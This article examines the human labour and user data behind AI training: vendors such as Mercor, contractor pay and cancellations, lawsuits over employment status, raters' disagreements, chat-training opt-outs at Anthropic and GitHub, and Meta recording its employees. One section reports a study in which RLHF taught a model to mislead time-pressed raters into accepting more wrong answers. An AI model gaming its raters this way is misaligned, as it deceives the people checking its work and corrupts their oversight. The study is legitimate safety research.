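Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a marketplace for small tasks that computers did badly, such as labelling pictures or transcribing audio. Most tasks paid a few cents, according to FlowingData. Its workers labelled the photographs in ImageNet, the collection behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. In 2018 Amazon tried to turn the site into a labelling service for AI developers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*. Amazon closed it for good on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). A few people were still doing the work more or less full time when they heard it was closing, an organiser says in TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*.

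Outsourcing companies in Kenya employed labellers in offices. In late 2021 OpenAI hired one of them, Sama, to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for its models. *Time* reported in January 2023 that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour and that workers took home $1.32 to $2 of that, or 11 to 16%. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered benefits, offices and supervisors. Sama ended the contract early, in February 2022, and a year later gave up text work to focus on labelling images. Scale AI blocked Kenyans from its Remotasks platform in March 2024.

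### Where Mercor's revenue goes

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment service that matched engineers abroad with technology companies, and moved into training data when AI developers kept asking it for professionals. The research firm Sacra estimates that by the end of October 2026 customers were spending through Mercor at an annual rate of $3 billion, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. Contractors receive 60 to 70% of that spending and earn more than $85 an hour on average.

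On November 10, 2026, Mercor co-founder Foody announced a $750 million funding round that valued the company at $20 billion (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026). Some of the money went to employees who sold shares. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor has not disclosed how much, so outsiders can't tell how much new capital the company received.

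Riley also reports Foody's statement that annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June, which means customers spent about $167 million that month. The average for the first half of the year was only about $102 million a month. Annualising assumes that revenue will stay at the latest month's level for a year, which is optimistic in a business where customers cancel projects at a few days' notice.

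If customers do spend $2 billion in a year, contractors get $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion of it. Mercor keeps the other $600 million to $800 million, which has to cover its own staff, computing, recruitment and taxes. Its valuation is 10 times the $2 billion and 25 to 33 times what it keeps.

Gross revenue overstates the size of the company. Suppose a lab pays a vendor $100 for an hour of a lawyer's time, and the vendor pays the lawyer $65. The vendor reports $100 of gross revenue. If the lab paid the lawyer directly and gave the vendor a $35 fee, the vendor would report only $35, although the work and everyone's earnings would be the same. A software company with $2 billion in sales has no comparable payment to pass on.

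The average hourly rate is also a poor guide to what people earn in a year. According to earlier figures in Sacra's profile of the company, Mercor paid contractors more than $2 million a day, and more than 30,000 of them worked each week. That comes to about $470 a week each, or five and a half hours at $85 an hour. Some people work full time and many others get very little work. Foody writes that Mercor's network has more than five million experts "getting paid" to train models, but Sacra counts a little over 100,000 contractors hired to date. Most of the five million have presumably signed up and never worked.

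### One task from start to finish

Katya, who asked reporters to use a pseudonym, was a freelance journalist before she moved into content marketing, where AI took over much of the work. She found Mercor through an online advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour. An AI interviewer called Melvin asked her specific questions about her CV. According to Contrary Research, candidates can retake this interview up to three times, and some also do written exercises that Mercor scores with a rubric.

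A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software called Insightful on her computer. Insightful records working time to the second and prompts people who stop typing to confirm that they are still working. Mercor can deduct time that the software classes as unproductive.

Katya joined a chat channel where hundreds of people were already working on the project. Each of them wrote a request that someone might make to a chatbot, an ideal answer, and then a rubric for grading answers. For example, the request might be for a plan to advertise a new bakery for $2,000, and the rubric might give points for staying within the budget and deduct them for inventing the price of a newspaper advertisement. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the finished files. Katya enjoyed the work and thought the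 pay was very good.

On some projects, the lab wants only requests that its current model fails, which workers call "stumpers", so the writer has to test ideas on the model until it fails one. Workers may also write out each step that led them to the ideal answer, in the style of a chatbot's reasoning. For training environments, Mercor puts together teams of consultants, bankers or lawyers who act out a company project, such as a mining firm deciding whether to build data centres. They produce a hundred or more emails, forecasts and slide decks, which another team uses to set tasks for a model.

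### Cancellations, pay cuts and unnamed clients

Mercor paused Katya's project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money to rent a flat. A later project was nearly identical, but she also had to find requests that stumped the model, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

Work is interrupted partly because of how labs develop models. A lab orders a batch of chemistry tasks, stops to see whether they improve the model, and then orders more, asks for something different or goes to another vendor. The vendor may already have quoted a price. Suppose it agreed to deliver 1,000 tasks for $400 each and expects each to take five hours at $50 an hour. Wages come to $250,000, leaving the vendor $150,000. If the lab's revised instructions add two hours to each task, wages rise to $350,000 and the vendor is left with only $50,000. It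 can avoid the extra wages by keeping the five-hour target, but workers then have to rush or finish in their own time. Chris, a television producer, switched off Insightful and worked unpaid whenever he went over the target, because colleagues who admitted to being slow had disappeared from the project.

The best-known pay cut came in November 2025, when Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. The project was supposed to last until the end of the year. Mercor invited them to a new project with the same work at $16 an hour, which was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not recruit in those states but that people already on the project could continue. Mercor said the new project would offer steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours.

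Workers often don't know which lab they are working for. Managers use a code name for the project and call the customer "the client". Workers who find out the client's name are not allowed to tell even their colleagues, and they can describe the work only vaguely on a CV, for example as improving models for a leading AI lab.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, answered that this is project work that can stop at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints come from people who expected a full-time job. That describes the contract fairly, but it doesn't explain why managers told people that projects would last weeks longer than they did, or why they expected workers to respond at all hours. People with grievances are more likely to talk to reporters, and no vendor publishes figures on how often it cancels projects early. Some contractors do well, including a playwright who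 was making $10,000 a month.

Mercor is not unusual. On Surge AI's platform, people whose work has ended may get no message and just find their task list empty.

### The lawsuits over employment status

Vendors treat these workers as independent contractors, who have no right to overtime pay, paid leave or unemployment benefits. Workers have sued the largest vendors, arguing that they are employees. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* explains that California law presumes these workers are employees unless the company proves that they are free from its control, do work outside its usual business, and have their own independent businesses doing that kind of work.

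A lawyer with her own practice might meet the third condition. The first would be difficult to prove for someone whose computer reports every idle minute, and the second looks even harder to prove for a company that sells training data. Mercor's best answer is probably that its business is matching experts with customers. But it also assigns the tasks, sets the target times and checks the results.

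No court seems to have decided the question for this industry. Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to people who worked for it while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. It denied liability, and a judge has given the settlement preliminary approval. King & Siegel, which represents employees in such cases, regards the payment as a sign that the California test is hard for vendors to pass. Scale may also have settled because a trial would have been expensive whether it won or lost.

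Surge has faced a similar case in California since May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). By early 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor. Another followed in a Texas federal court in May, on behalf of more than 30,000 people, according to Koo's *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (2026). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send that case to arbitration, according to Morse's *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (2026). The judge does not appear to have ruled yet.

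Arbitration is a private hearing, usually for one worker at a time. If each of 30,000 people had lost $2,000, a class action would be worth $60 million and would attract good lawyers, but few people would go through a hearing alone for $2,000. Workers can't count on the federal government to bring the case for them either. The Labor Department dropped an investigation of Scale in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF.

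### Who can bargain

Pay for training data work varies enormously. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* also mentions a radiologist who reportedly earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. The top rate for lawyers is 25 times what Mercor paid people to tag Instagram videos. A specialist who can earn $300 an hour from her own clients won't work for less without a good reason, so the vendor has to match that. For people who tag videos, the alternative is mostly another platform that pays about the same.

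A rare skill gives a worker a strong bargaining position only while a lab needs it. One man with a master's degree in linguistics had steady rubric work for a year. By late 2025, models could answer his questions about obscure theories and Indigenous languages, and he went from three or four rubrics a week to about one. Five months after the project ended, he still hadn't found another.

Secrecy weakens the bargaining position of even people with scarce knowledge. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, says the labs benefit from it because workers can't use their experience to ask for more elsewhere. Forty paediatric radiologists on one project could plausibly hold out together for better terms, but they would have to know who the others were. When Mercor moved people to the $16 project, it also stopped them from sending one another direct messages.

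Vendors have a lot of power over individual contractors but much less over the labs, which provide most of their income and can take an order elsewhere. A senior employee at a major vendor describes training a thousand people for a purchase that fell through. Because the vendor had hired contractors, the cancellation cost it little, but the workers lost the wages they had expected. Vendors' owners have done very well under this arrangement. Mercor's three founders, who were 23 in July 2026, would each be worth an estimated $4.3 billion if the company were valued at $20 billion (Nieva, 2026, *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd*).

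The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks workers may need something like a union that owns their data collectively and stops companies from playing them off against one another. One obstacle, according to Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing several vendors, is that a vendor can respond to higher pay in California by hiring people elsewhere. Uber drivers, by contrast, have to be in the same city as their passengers, so they can campaign for rules there. A union would therefore have the best chance among people whose knowledge is tied to a place, such as lawyers who know California employment law.

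### Paying experts to train their replacements

An Emmy-winning documentary maker compared the work to being handed a shovel and told to dig his own grave. Some contractors say they have already lost work to AI. Chris previously drafted episodes of a television show, and he learned that the producers had replaced him with ChatGPT. Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, lost 85% of her work in a year, which she blames on image generators.

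Each person has a reason to take the work even if all of them would be better off refusing. Suppose a lab needs 50 illustrators and 1,000 are qualified. If one turns down $3,000, the vendor asks another, and the model isn't delayed. Nearly all of them would have to refuse to delay it, which is unlikely when illustrators need rent money this month.

Foody replies that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable, because every job will need AI agents that someone has to train and test. Sacra's revenue estimates support him so far, since spending through Mercor roughly quadrupled in ten months while models improved quickly. Much of that work also remains to be done. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations have even one task covered by at least five prompts in public benchmarks.

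The map is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts 29 public benchmarks, while most of what labs buy is private. A lab may already own thousands of tasks for an occupation that appears blank. Other occupations may be blank because nobody would pay much for a model that could do them. When demand shifts to harder work, that work usually goes to different people. The linguist who ran out of questions saw advertisements for doctors, teachers and human resources managers, but he could not retrain for any of these jobs in time for a lab's next order.

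Mary L. Gray, who co-wrote *Ghost Work*, a book about hidden online labour, gives another reason to doubt full replacement. She says in Malone (2026), *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, that technology researchers have no training in the social dynamics of human behaviour. But labs can hire people who do, and Mercor is trying to capture some of what happens between colleagues in its simulated offices. Replacement is more likely to be partial, with models first taking over the parts of a job that someone can describe in a rubric. That would still leave many professionals with less work, or correcting a model's drafts for lower fees.

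### Contractors who ask a chatbot

Labs pay for human judgment because they want something a model couldn't have written. All the big vendors forbid contractors to use AI, but the rule is hard to enforce, and they cite it as one reason for using monitoring software.

In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West ran the best-known early experiment on whether crowd workers use language models. They asked 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, recorded whether they typed or pasted their text, and trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's writing. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small and ChatGPT did the task well, so the figure is not a good estimate of language model use across all online work.

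A larger follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, on the research platform Prolific, put the share at around 30% when the instructions didn't mention chatbots. Asking people not to use chatbots and making copying and pasting awkward cut this by about half. The chatbot-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, reports a separate survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions.

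Detection has since become harder. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that filled in surveys posing as a person, and it passed 99.8% of the standard checks for inattentive or automated respondents. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for the experts at Mercor or Surge. They earn more and have more to lose, but their task is also harder to finish on time. One retail expert's job was to invent requests that a model would fail. When Mercor cut her target time from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for a request they couldn't answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

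Copied answers also undermine the usual protection against mistakes, which is to ask several people. If three raters are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If all three copy their answer from the same chatbot, and it is right 75% of the time, so is their vote. The vendor could also mistake their perfect agreement for a sign of quality.

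### Whose judgment the ratings record

Honest raters often disagree. In 2022 Anthropic found that its researchers and contractors agreed on which of two answers was better only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), by Michael Zhang and colleagues, found that most such disagreements had causes other than carelessness, often ambiguous requests or raters' different tastes in length and style.

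A standard reward model can't preserve both preferences when raters disagree. If 60% of raters prefer a short answer to a question and 40% prefer a long one, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the short answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards short answers for everyone. Hiring more raters of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 60%, but the model would still be pushed towards short answers for the 40% who prefer long ones.

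The choice of raters therefore determines whose preferences prevail. To study this, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM dataset (2024), for which 1,500 people from 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. Each participant filled in a survey, so researchers can link a rating to the person who gave it. People over 55 were more likely than those under 25 to bring up elections, for instance, and the models' ranking depended on which people the researchers included. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and mostly in English, so the dataset misses people who don't do online tasks.

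The experts who write rubrics are also a selected group. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), they include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. This selection probably has little effect on rubrics that check whether a dose is correct. It could have more effect on rubrics that judge how cautious a doctor should be or when a lawyer should advise a client to settle, since a senior doctor with a full clinic has less time to write rubrics than a newly qualified one. Labs rarely publish who wrote their rubrics, so outsiders can't check whether a model has learned the habits of a whole profession or only those of the members who took this work.

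### Speed targets and strict guidelines

Raters in a hurry are easier to fool. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. They then trained the model with rewards based on human approval and repeated the test. The model's accuracy did not improve, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% on questions about long passages and from 30% to 48% on programming tasks.

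The experiment had no group with unlimited time, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from haste. But checking a subtle claim takes longer than noticing a confident tone, so a shorter time target gives raters more reason to rely on tone. A vendor that cuts the time for each task from eight hours to three and a half probably introduces some of this problem into its customer's data. The lab could get better data for the same money by paying for fewer tasks and allowing more time for each.

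Strict guidelines make raters more consistent. In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues asked some people whether they personally found a post hateful and others whether it met a given definition, and the second group agreed with each other far more often. A lab that wants a model to follow one policy needs that consistency, but the raters' agreement isn't evidence that they, let alone the public, think the policy is right.

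Guidelines can also make the data too uniform. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2023), Mihir Parmar and colleagues examined the instructions for 14 language datasets and found that workers copied patterns from the examples they were given. If all three samples in a vendor's guide to writing rubrics reward a summary at the top, many contractors will reward one too, including those who would never start their own work with one.

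## How Claude and GitHub Copilot came to train on users' conversations

Mercor pays contractors to invent requests that people might make to a chatbot. A company with a popular chatbot receives millions of real requests every day for free. Even so, Anthropic and GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, long avoided training on this material. Anthropic didn't use ordinary people's chats with Claude. Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026) reports that GitHub had stated that it didn't train on data from any plan of its coding assistant, Copilot. Both companies changed their policies within seven months of each other.

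### Anthropic's pop-up

On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that people on the Free, Pro and Max plans could now choose whether it trained models on their chats and their sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool. Existing users had until October 8 to decide, ten days longer than Anthropic first planned. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Those who agreed also let Anthropic keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. Old chats stayed out of training unless the user resumed them.

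Anthropic said that training on real conversations would make later models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It said this would also improve the systems that detect harmful use, so that they flagged fewer harmless chats. Loizos (2025), in *Anthropic users face a new choice*, suspected a more commercial motive, that Anthropic needed such data to compete with OpenAI and Google. Both explanations could be true, since a better model is also easier to sell.

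Anthropic described the change as "giving users the choice". *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic's description is fair in that nobody's chats went into training just because they had overlooked an email. But people who didn't want Anthropic to train on their chats gained nothing from the new choice, because the old policy had protected them by default.

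Critics mostly objected to the design of the pop-up. Loizos describes a large heading about updated terms, a prominent black "Accept" button and, in smaller print below it, a switch for training that Anthropic had preset to "On". Clicking "Accept" therefore also gave permission to train unless the user first turned the switch off, and the switch was easy to miss in the middle of a task. Two buttons of equal size, one to allow training and one to refuse it, would have avoided the problem.

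The privacy policy that took effect on September 10, 2026 kept the switch, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that if the switch is on, Anthropic may train on the entire conversation, including anything the user copied into it, but not on files in a connected service such as Google Drive. Incognito chats are not used for training, whatever the setting. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, and mpgone's *Does Anthropic train on your data?* notes that this applies even after an opt-out. Anthropic may also train misuse-detection models on chats that its safety systems flag.

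### What Copilot records

On March 25, 2026, GitHub announced that from April 24 it would train on data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. Unlike Claude users, programmers who ignored the announcement were included without having to click anything.

Copilot can record much more than a conversation. GitHub lists the user's requests, the code around the cursor, comments and documentation, file names, the project's structure and how the user moves around in it. Copilot also records which suggestions the user accepts or changes. GitHub doesn't train on private projects "at rest", meaning the stored files, but it may train on the parts that Copilot processes while someone is working. If a programmer has 200 private files and Copilot reads passages from ten of them, only those passages can go into training.

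GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, which may use it to develop its own AI. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), a user's opt-out also applies to Microsoft's use of the data. GitHub says it won't give the data to outside model providers for their own training.

GitHub cited an earlier trial to support the change. Over the previous year it had trained on data from Microsoft employees, and users then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. GitHub gave no figures and didn't describe a comparison group. Accepted code can also contain mistakes that the programmer finds only later. The result makes it plausible that such data helps, but outsiders can't tell how much.

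GitHub also appealed to industry practice, pointing to similar terms at Microsoft, the software company JetBrains and Anthropic, according to heise's *Only with opt-out* (2026). Anthropic's policy had become a precedent in less than seven months. Users complained to GitHub that the switch covers a whole account, so they can't share a hobby project while keeping a client's code out. Some asked for a discount in return for their data. The coding company Tenki found the switch's label misleading because the statement that users who disabled training "won't have access to the feature" implied that they would lose Copilot.

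In August 2026 GitHub announced that it would merge several Copilot products and keep chats on its website for the life of the account instead of 28 days. The change would take effect on September 28 at the earliest (GitHub, 2026). Longer storage gives the company much more to train on if a user has left on the setting that allows training, though it doesn't itself give permission to train.

### Other chatbots and the exemption for businesses

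AI companies now usually train on individual users' chats by default. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) reports that this is the case for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and Grok, and that Meta's rules vary by country. The table gives the terms for individual users of three products.

| Product | How to refuse | What the company may still keep or use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use Temporary Chat | Whole conversations that the user rates |
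| Gemini | Turn off "Keep Activity", or use a temporary chat | Chats sent with feedback, and chats that human reviewers have already read, for up to three years |
| Meta AI | Object, in the EU and UK; most other users can only delete chats | Chats the user has not deleted |

Some of these opt-outs remove a feature or leave some data uncovered. A Gemini user who turns off Keep Activity also loses the saved history, because Google then keeps new chats for only 72 hours, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the ChatGPT setting doesn't affect training on a user's full working environment in Codex, its coding tool, which has a separate control for this. In late 2024, Meta offered no opt-out outside Europe and Brazil, though it promised not to train on chats that people had deleted, according to Axios'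 *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024). Meta has since introduced new terms that let British and EU users object to certain uses "for now", according to Cole's *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (2026).

Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub don't train on business customers' data by default, and OpenAI does so only if an organisation opts in. The default depends on the type of account, not on how much the customer pays. A programmer on Claude Max, Anthropic's most expensive individual plan, has the same default training setting as someone on the free plan, while a start-up that spends a few dollars on Anthropic's API is exempt.

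GitHub says it exempts business customers because its contracts with them prohibit training. But GitHub wrote those contracts, and it probably included the prohibition because many companies would otherwise refuse to buy the product. A bank's prompts can contain trade secrets and customers' records, and the bank is liable if they leak. Suppose the bank pays $20 a month for each of 5,000 programmers, or $1.2 million a year. One lawyer can read the terms for all of them and threaten to take the whole sum to another vendor. Five thousand individuals paying the same price bring in the same revenue, but each would have to read the terms and could only threaten to withdraw $240 a year.

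The exemption for companies also weakens any claim that labs can't work with opt-in consent, because labs already offer it to customers who insist. Companies use the same models as everyone else, so they benefit from training on individuals' chats without contributing their own.

Separating consumer accounts from business accounts doesn't reliably protect employers' data. One programmer pointed out in an online discussion quoted by letscooking that code typed into a personal account might belong to the user's employer. GitHub excludes projects owned by its enterprise customers from training. But an employee who pastes a confidential contract into a personal Claude account puts it under the consumer terms, and the employer never sees the training setting.

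### How much a preset switch changes

Neither Anthropic nor GitHub appears to have published how many users opted out, so outsiders have to estimate the effect from other cases. In a closely related experiment, reported in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people who had filled in an online health survey whether they would accept messages about further surveys. When people had to tick a box to agree, 48% took part, compared with 96% when they had to tick a box to refuse.

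Claude's pop-up was a little different because users had to respond to it. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would donate their organs. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79% when they had to choose with neither answer preset. Forcing a choice had nearly the same result as an opt-out, but only because most participants were willing to donate.

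People may be less willing to share data. Since 2021, Apple has made apps ask permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites, with one button for each answer. In 2022, the analytics company Flurry estimated that about a quarter of users worldwide agreed. Advertising is probably a less popular purpose than improving a chatbot, so more people might say yes to a neutral question about AI training.

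Suppose a lab has 50 million users who each have 20 conversations a month. If the switch is preset to on and 10% opt out, the lab can train on 900 million conversations a month from 45 million people. If it instead asks a neutral question and 75% refuse, as with Apple's prompt, it gets 250 million conversations a month from 12.5 million people. The preset adds 32.5 million people who would have refused if asked, though the lab would have a very large supply without them.

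A competitor with 500,000 users would get 9 million conversations a month with the preset switch and 2.5 million with the neutral question. It would lose the same share of its conversations as a larger lab, but it has far fewer to begin with. A rule requiring opt-in consent could therefore hurt small labs more than large ones, even though it would protect users equally well at both.

Programmers who read terms closely are probably more likely to opt out, and their long debugging sessions are among the most useful data. If 10% of users opt out and each have five times as many conversations as other users, the lab loses 36% of conversations as training data (0.5 / 1.4).

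### Why low prices don't show that people value privacy little

Many users leave the training setting on even though they get no money for their chats, but this doesn't show that they care little about privacy. Even selling their data wouldn't show that, as Daron Acemoglu and colleagues explain in *Too Much Data* (2022). One person's data often reveals something about others, and people have less reason to protect information that someone else has already given away.

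Their argument works with two people. Suppose a platform wants to predict some private characteristic of Ben and Anna, and the two are similar, with a correlation of ρ. In a simplified version of the model, the platform learns everything it wants about Ben if he sells his data, and this also removes a share ρ² of its uncertainty about Anna. If ρ is 0.9, that share is 81%. Anna's own data then reveals only the remaining 19%, so the lowest price she will accept is

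p = v × (1 − ρ²),

where v is the value she places on keeping her information entirely private.

Suppose v is $80 for Anna and $50 for Ben, and full information about either is worth $100 to the platform. If Anna were the only seller, she would want at least $80. Once Ben sells, she will accept 0.19 × $80, or $15.20. Likewise, once Anna sells, Ben will accept 0.19 × $50, or $9.50. The platform gets full information about both for $24.70, although they value their privacy at $130 in total. An economist who inferred the value of their privacy from these prices would underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

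In that example, the platform gains $200, which is more than Anna and Ben lose together. But if Anna valued her privacy at $300, Ben's sale alone would cost her 81% of that, or $243. Ben's own $50 loss would bring the total to $293, while the platform would gain only $181. Ben has no reason to count Anna's loss when he decides whether to sell. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. They propose an intermediary that would remove from each person's data any information about people who haven't agreed to share theirs.

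In Jones and Tonetti's model, discussed earlier, giving people ownership of their data came close to the best possible outcome. But the model includes only how a person's data affects their own privacy. Ownership wouldn't protect Anna here, because Ben owns the data that reveals information about her.

The argument fits some chats well, but it fits routine programming less well. If Ben asks a chatbot how to deal with his sister Anna's drinking, he discloses her problem, and she can't opt his account out of training. If he gets help with a date format in Python, the lab learns most of what it would have learned from Anna's session on the same problem. Her session is then worth little to the lab, but she hasn't lost any privacy. Coding sessions could have a low price simply because many people have similar ones.

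### Whether chat logs give large labs a lasting lead

A popular product collects more interaction logs, the lab uses them to improve its model, and the better model attracts more users. If each of these effects were strong enough, newcomers could never catch up.

Logs show where answers fail and how common each kind of request is, so the lab can put its effort where people need it. They can also record corrections, which the web mostly lacks. A public code archive usually holds the version that worked, but if a Copilot user accepts a suggestion and then corrects one line, GitHub has the faulty version, the corrected version and the surrounding code.

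The clearest public evidence that such data helps comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. In September 2025 it reported that it had trained a new version of its autocomplete model by reinforcement learning on whether users accepted suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Part of the increase must come from leaving out doubtful suggestions rather than writing better ones, though programmers probably welcome that too.

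Ordinary conversations are harder to learn from. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi trained models on what users wrote after an unsatisfactory answer. This improved the models' answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Many users describe their problem poorly, so their complaints don't always show what a good answer would have been. Training on users' ratings can also do harm, as later cases show.

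More data of the same kind soon adds little. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues taught a pretrained model to be a capable assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. In a separate test with a smaller model, increasing the number of filtered examples from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange up to 16-fold did not improve its answers. But they tested a fairly simple skill, and scale could matter more for rare problems. If a programming error comes up once in 10 million conversations, a lab with 900 million conversations a month would see it about 90 times a month, while a lab with 9 million would see it about once.

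Search engines have had this feedback loop for much longer. In 2024 a US judge found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its competitors combined, and that this scale helped it improve its results, especially for rare queries. In 2025 he ordered Google to share some of this data with competitors. But Allcott and colleagues estimated that year, in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, that giving Microsoft Google's data on queries and clicks would have only a limited effect on market shares, so Google's data advantage may explain little of its lead.

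Newcomers can also start with public logs. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao and colleagues offered people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to collect and publish their conversations. They released a million conversations with more than 2.5 million exchanges. A small open model trained on them did better than other open models of its size, but still clearly worse than the OpenAI models whose answers it had learned from. A later release expanded the dataset to several million conversations.

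WildChat is tiny compared with what OpenAI collects. ChatGPT's users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and at that rate OpenAI receives 2.5 million messages in under 90 seconds. The original collection also comes from 2023 and 2024, before people routinely let AI agents work on a project for hours. A new lab can learn from it what people commonly ask a chatbot, but not how a programmer corrects an agent that has misunderstood the structure of a large project.

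Anthropic's history is good evidence that a lab can compete without training on consumer chats, since it did so for more than two years after launching Claude in 2023, while OpenAI was training on ChatGPT conversations. It had other sources of data, including contractors, its own staff and feedback that users chose to send. Its later change of policy suggests that it expected conversation logs to become more valuable, perhaps because coding sessions contain so many corrections and test results. A lab with many users probably gains an advantage in rare problems and new kinds of work, but it has to keep those users, since old logs become less useful as products change.

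### What users cannot take back

Opting out mainly affects the future, and the companies' policies differ on chats they have already stored. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the company stops using stored chats in new training runs when a user turns the setting off, but doesn't remove them from training already under way or from finished models. OpenAI promises only to keep new conversations out of training, and GitHub promises only to stop collecting data from that point on.

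Suppose a user lets Anthropic train on her chats in October 2025 and opts out two years later. Anthropic would leave those chats out of its next training run, but the models it had already trained on them would stay the same. A later model trained on those models' answers could still learn something from her chats.

A lab could remove her influence completely by training the model again without her chats, but it won't spend hundreds of millions of dollars to do that for one person. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, are meant to remove particular information from a finished model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested several of them. They retrained the altered models on some of the facts that were supposed to have been removed, then tested them on the others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy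 on those other facts, so most of the information had still been there.

Regulators can go further than individual users. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos without proper consent. Everalbum was a small company with a narrow product. Deleting a general-purpose model would affect millions of customers, so a regulator would hesitate to order it over a badly designed pop-up.

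## Meta's recording of its employees' work

A chatbot's owner can store what people type into the chatbot, but not what they do next, such as copying a figure into a spreadsheet or correcting an invoice. An employer can record these steps because it owns the computers. In April 2026 Meta started recording its employees' work this way to train its models. It stopped in June, after an employee found that anyone in the company could read the recordings.

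### What the web leaves out

A model that operates a computer receives a picture of the screen, chooses an action such as clicking a button or typing a word, and then receives a picture of the result. To learn this by imitation, it needs many examples of a screen paired with what a competent person did next. The web has plenty of finished spreadsheets but hardly any record of the clicks that produced them. Tutorials describe some of the steps but usually leave out the mistakes and the messages to colleagues.

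Alexandr Wang, whose lab at Meta trains the models the recordings were for, made a similar point in 2024, when he still ran Scale AI. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes him as saying that no pool of valuable data for agents was "just sitting around anywhere".

Small skills matter because office tasks have many steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step task only 8% of the time (0.95^50). At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. So a model that can write good code may still fail to file an expense claim because it keeps choosing the wrong menu item.

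An employer can collect such data cheaply because it already pays the staff who produce it. If 10,000 employees each produce five hours of recordings a day, the company gets 50,000 hours, which would cost $1.5 million a day from contractors at $30 an hour. A lab with 100 employees would get only 500 hours a day.

### The Model Capability Initiative

On April 21, 2026, a research scientist at Meta told colleagues about new software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The software would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on US employees' computers, and take occasional screenshots. The scientist wrote that Meta's models struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

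A day earlier, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had described a future in which agents mostly do the work while people direct and review them. He wanted the agents to learn from the moments when an employee had to step in.

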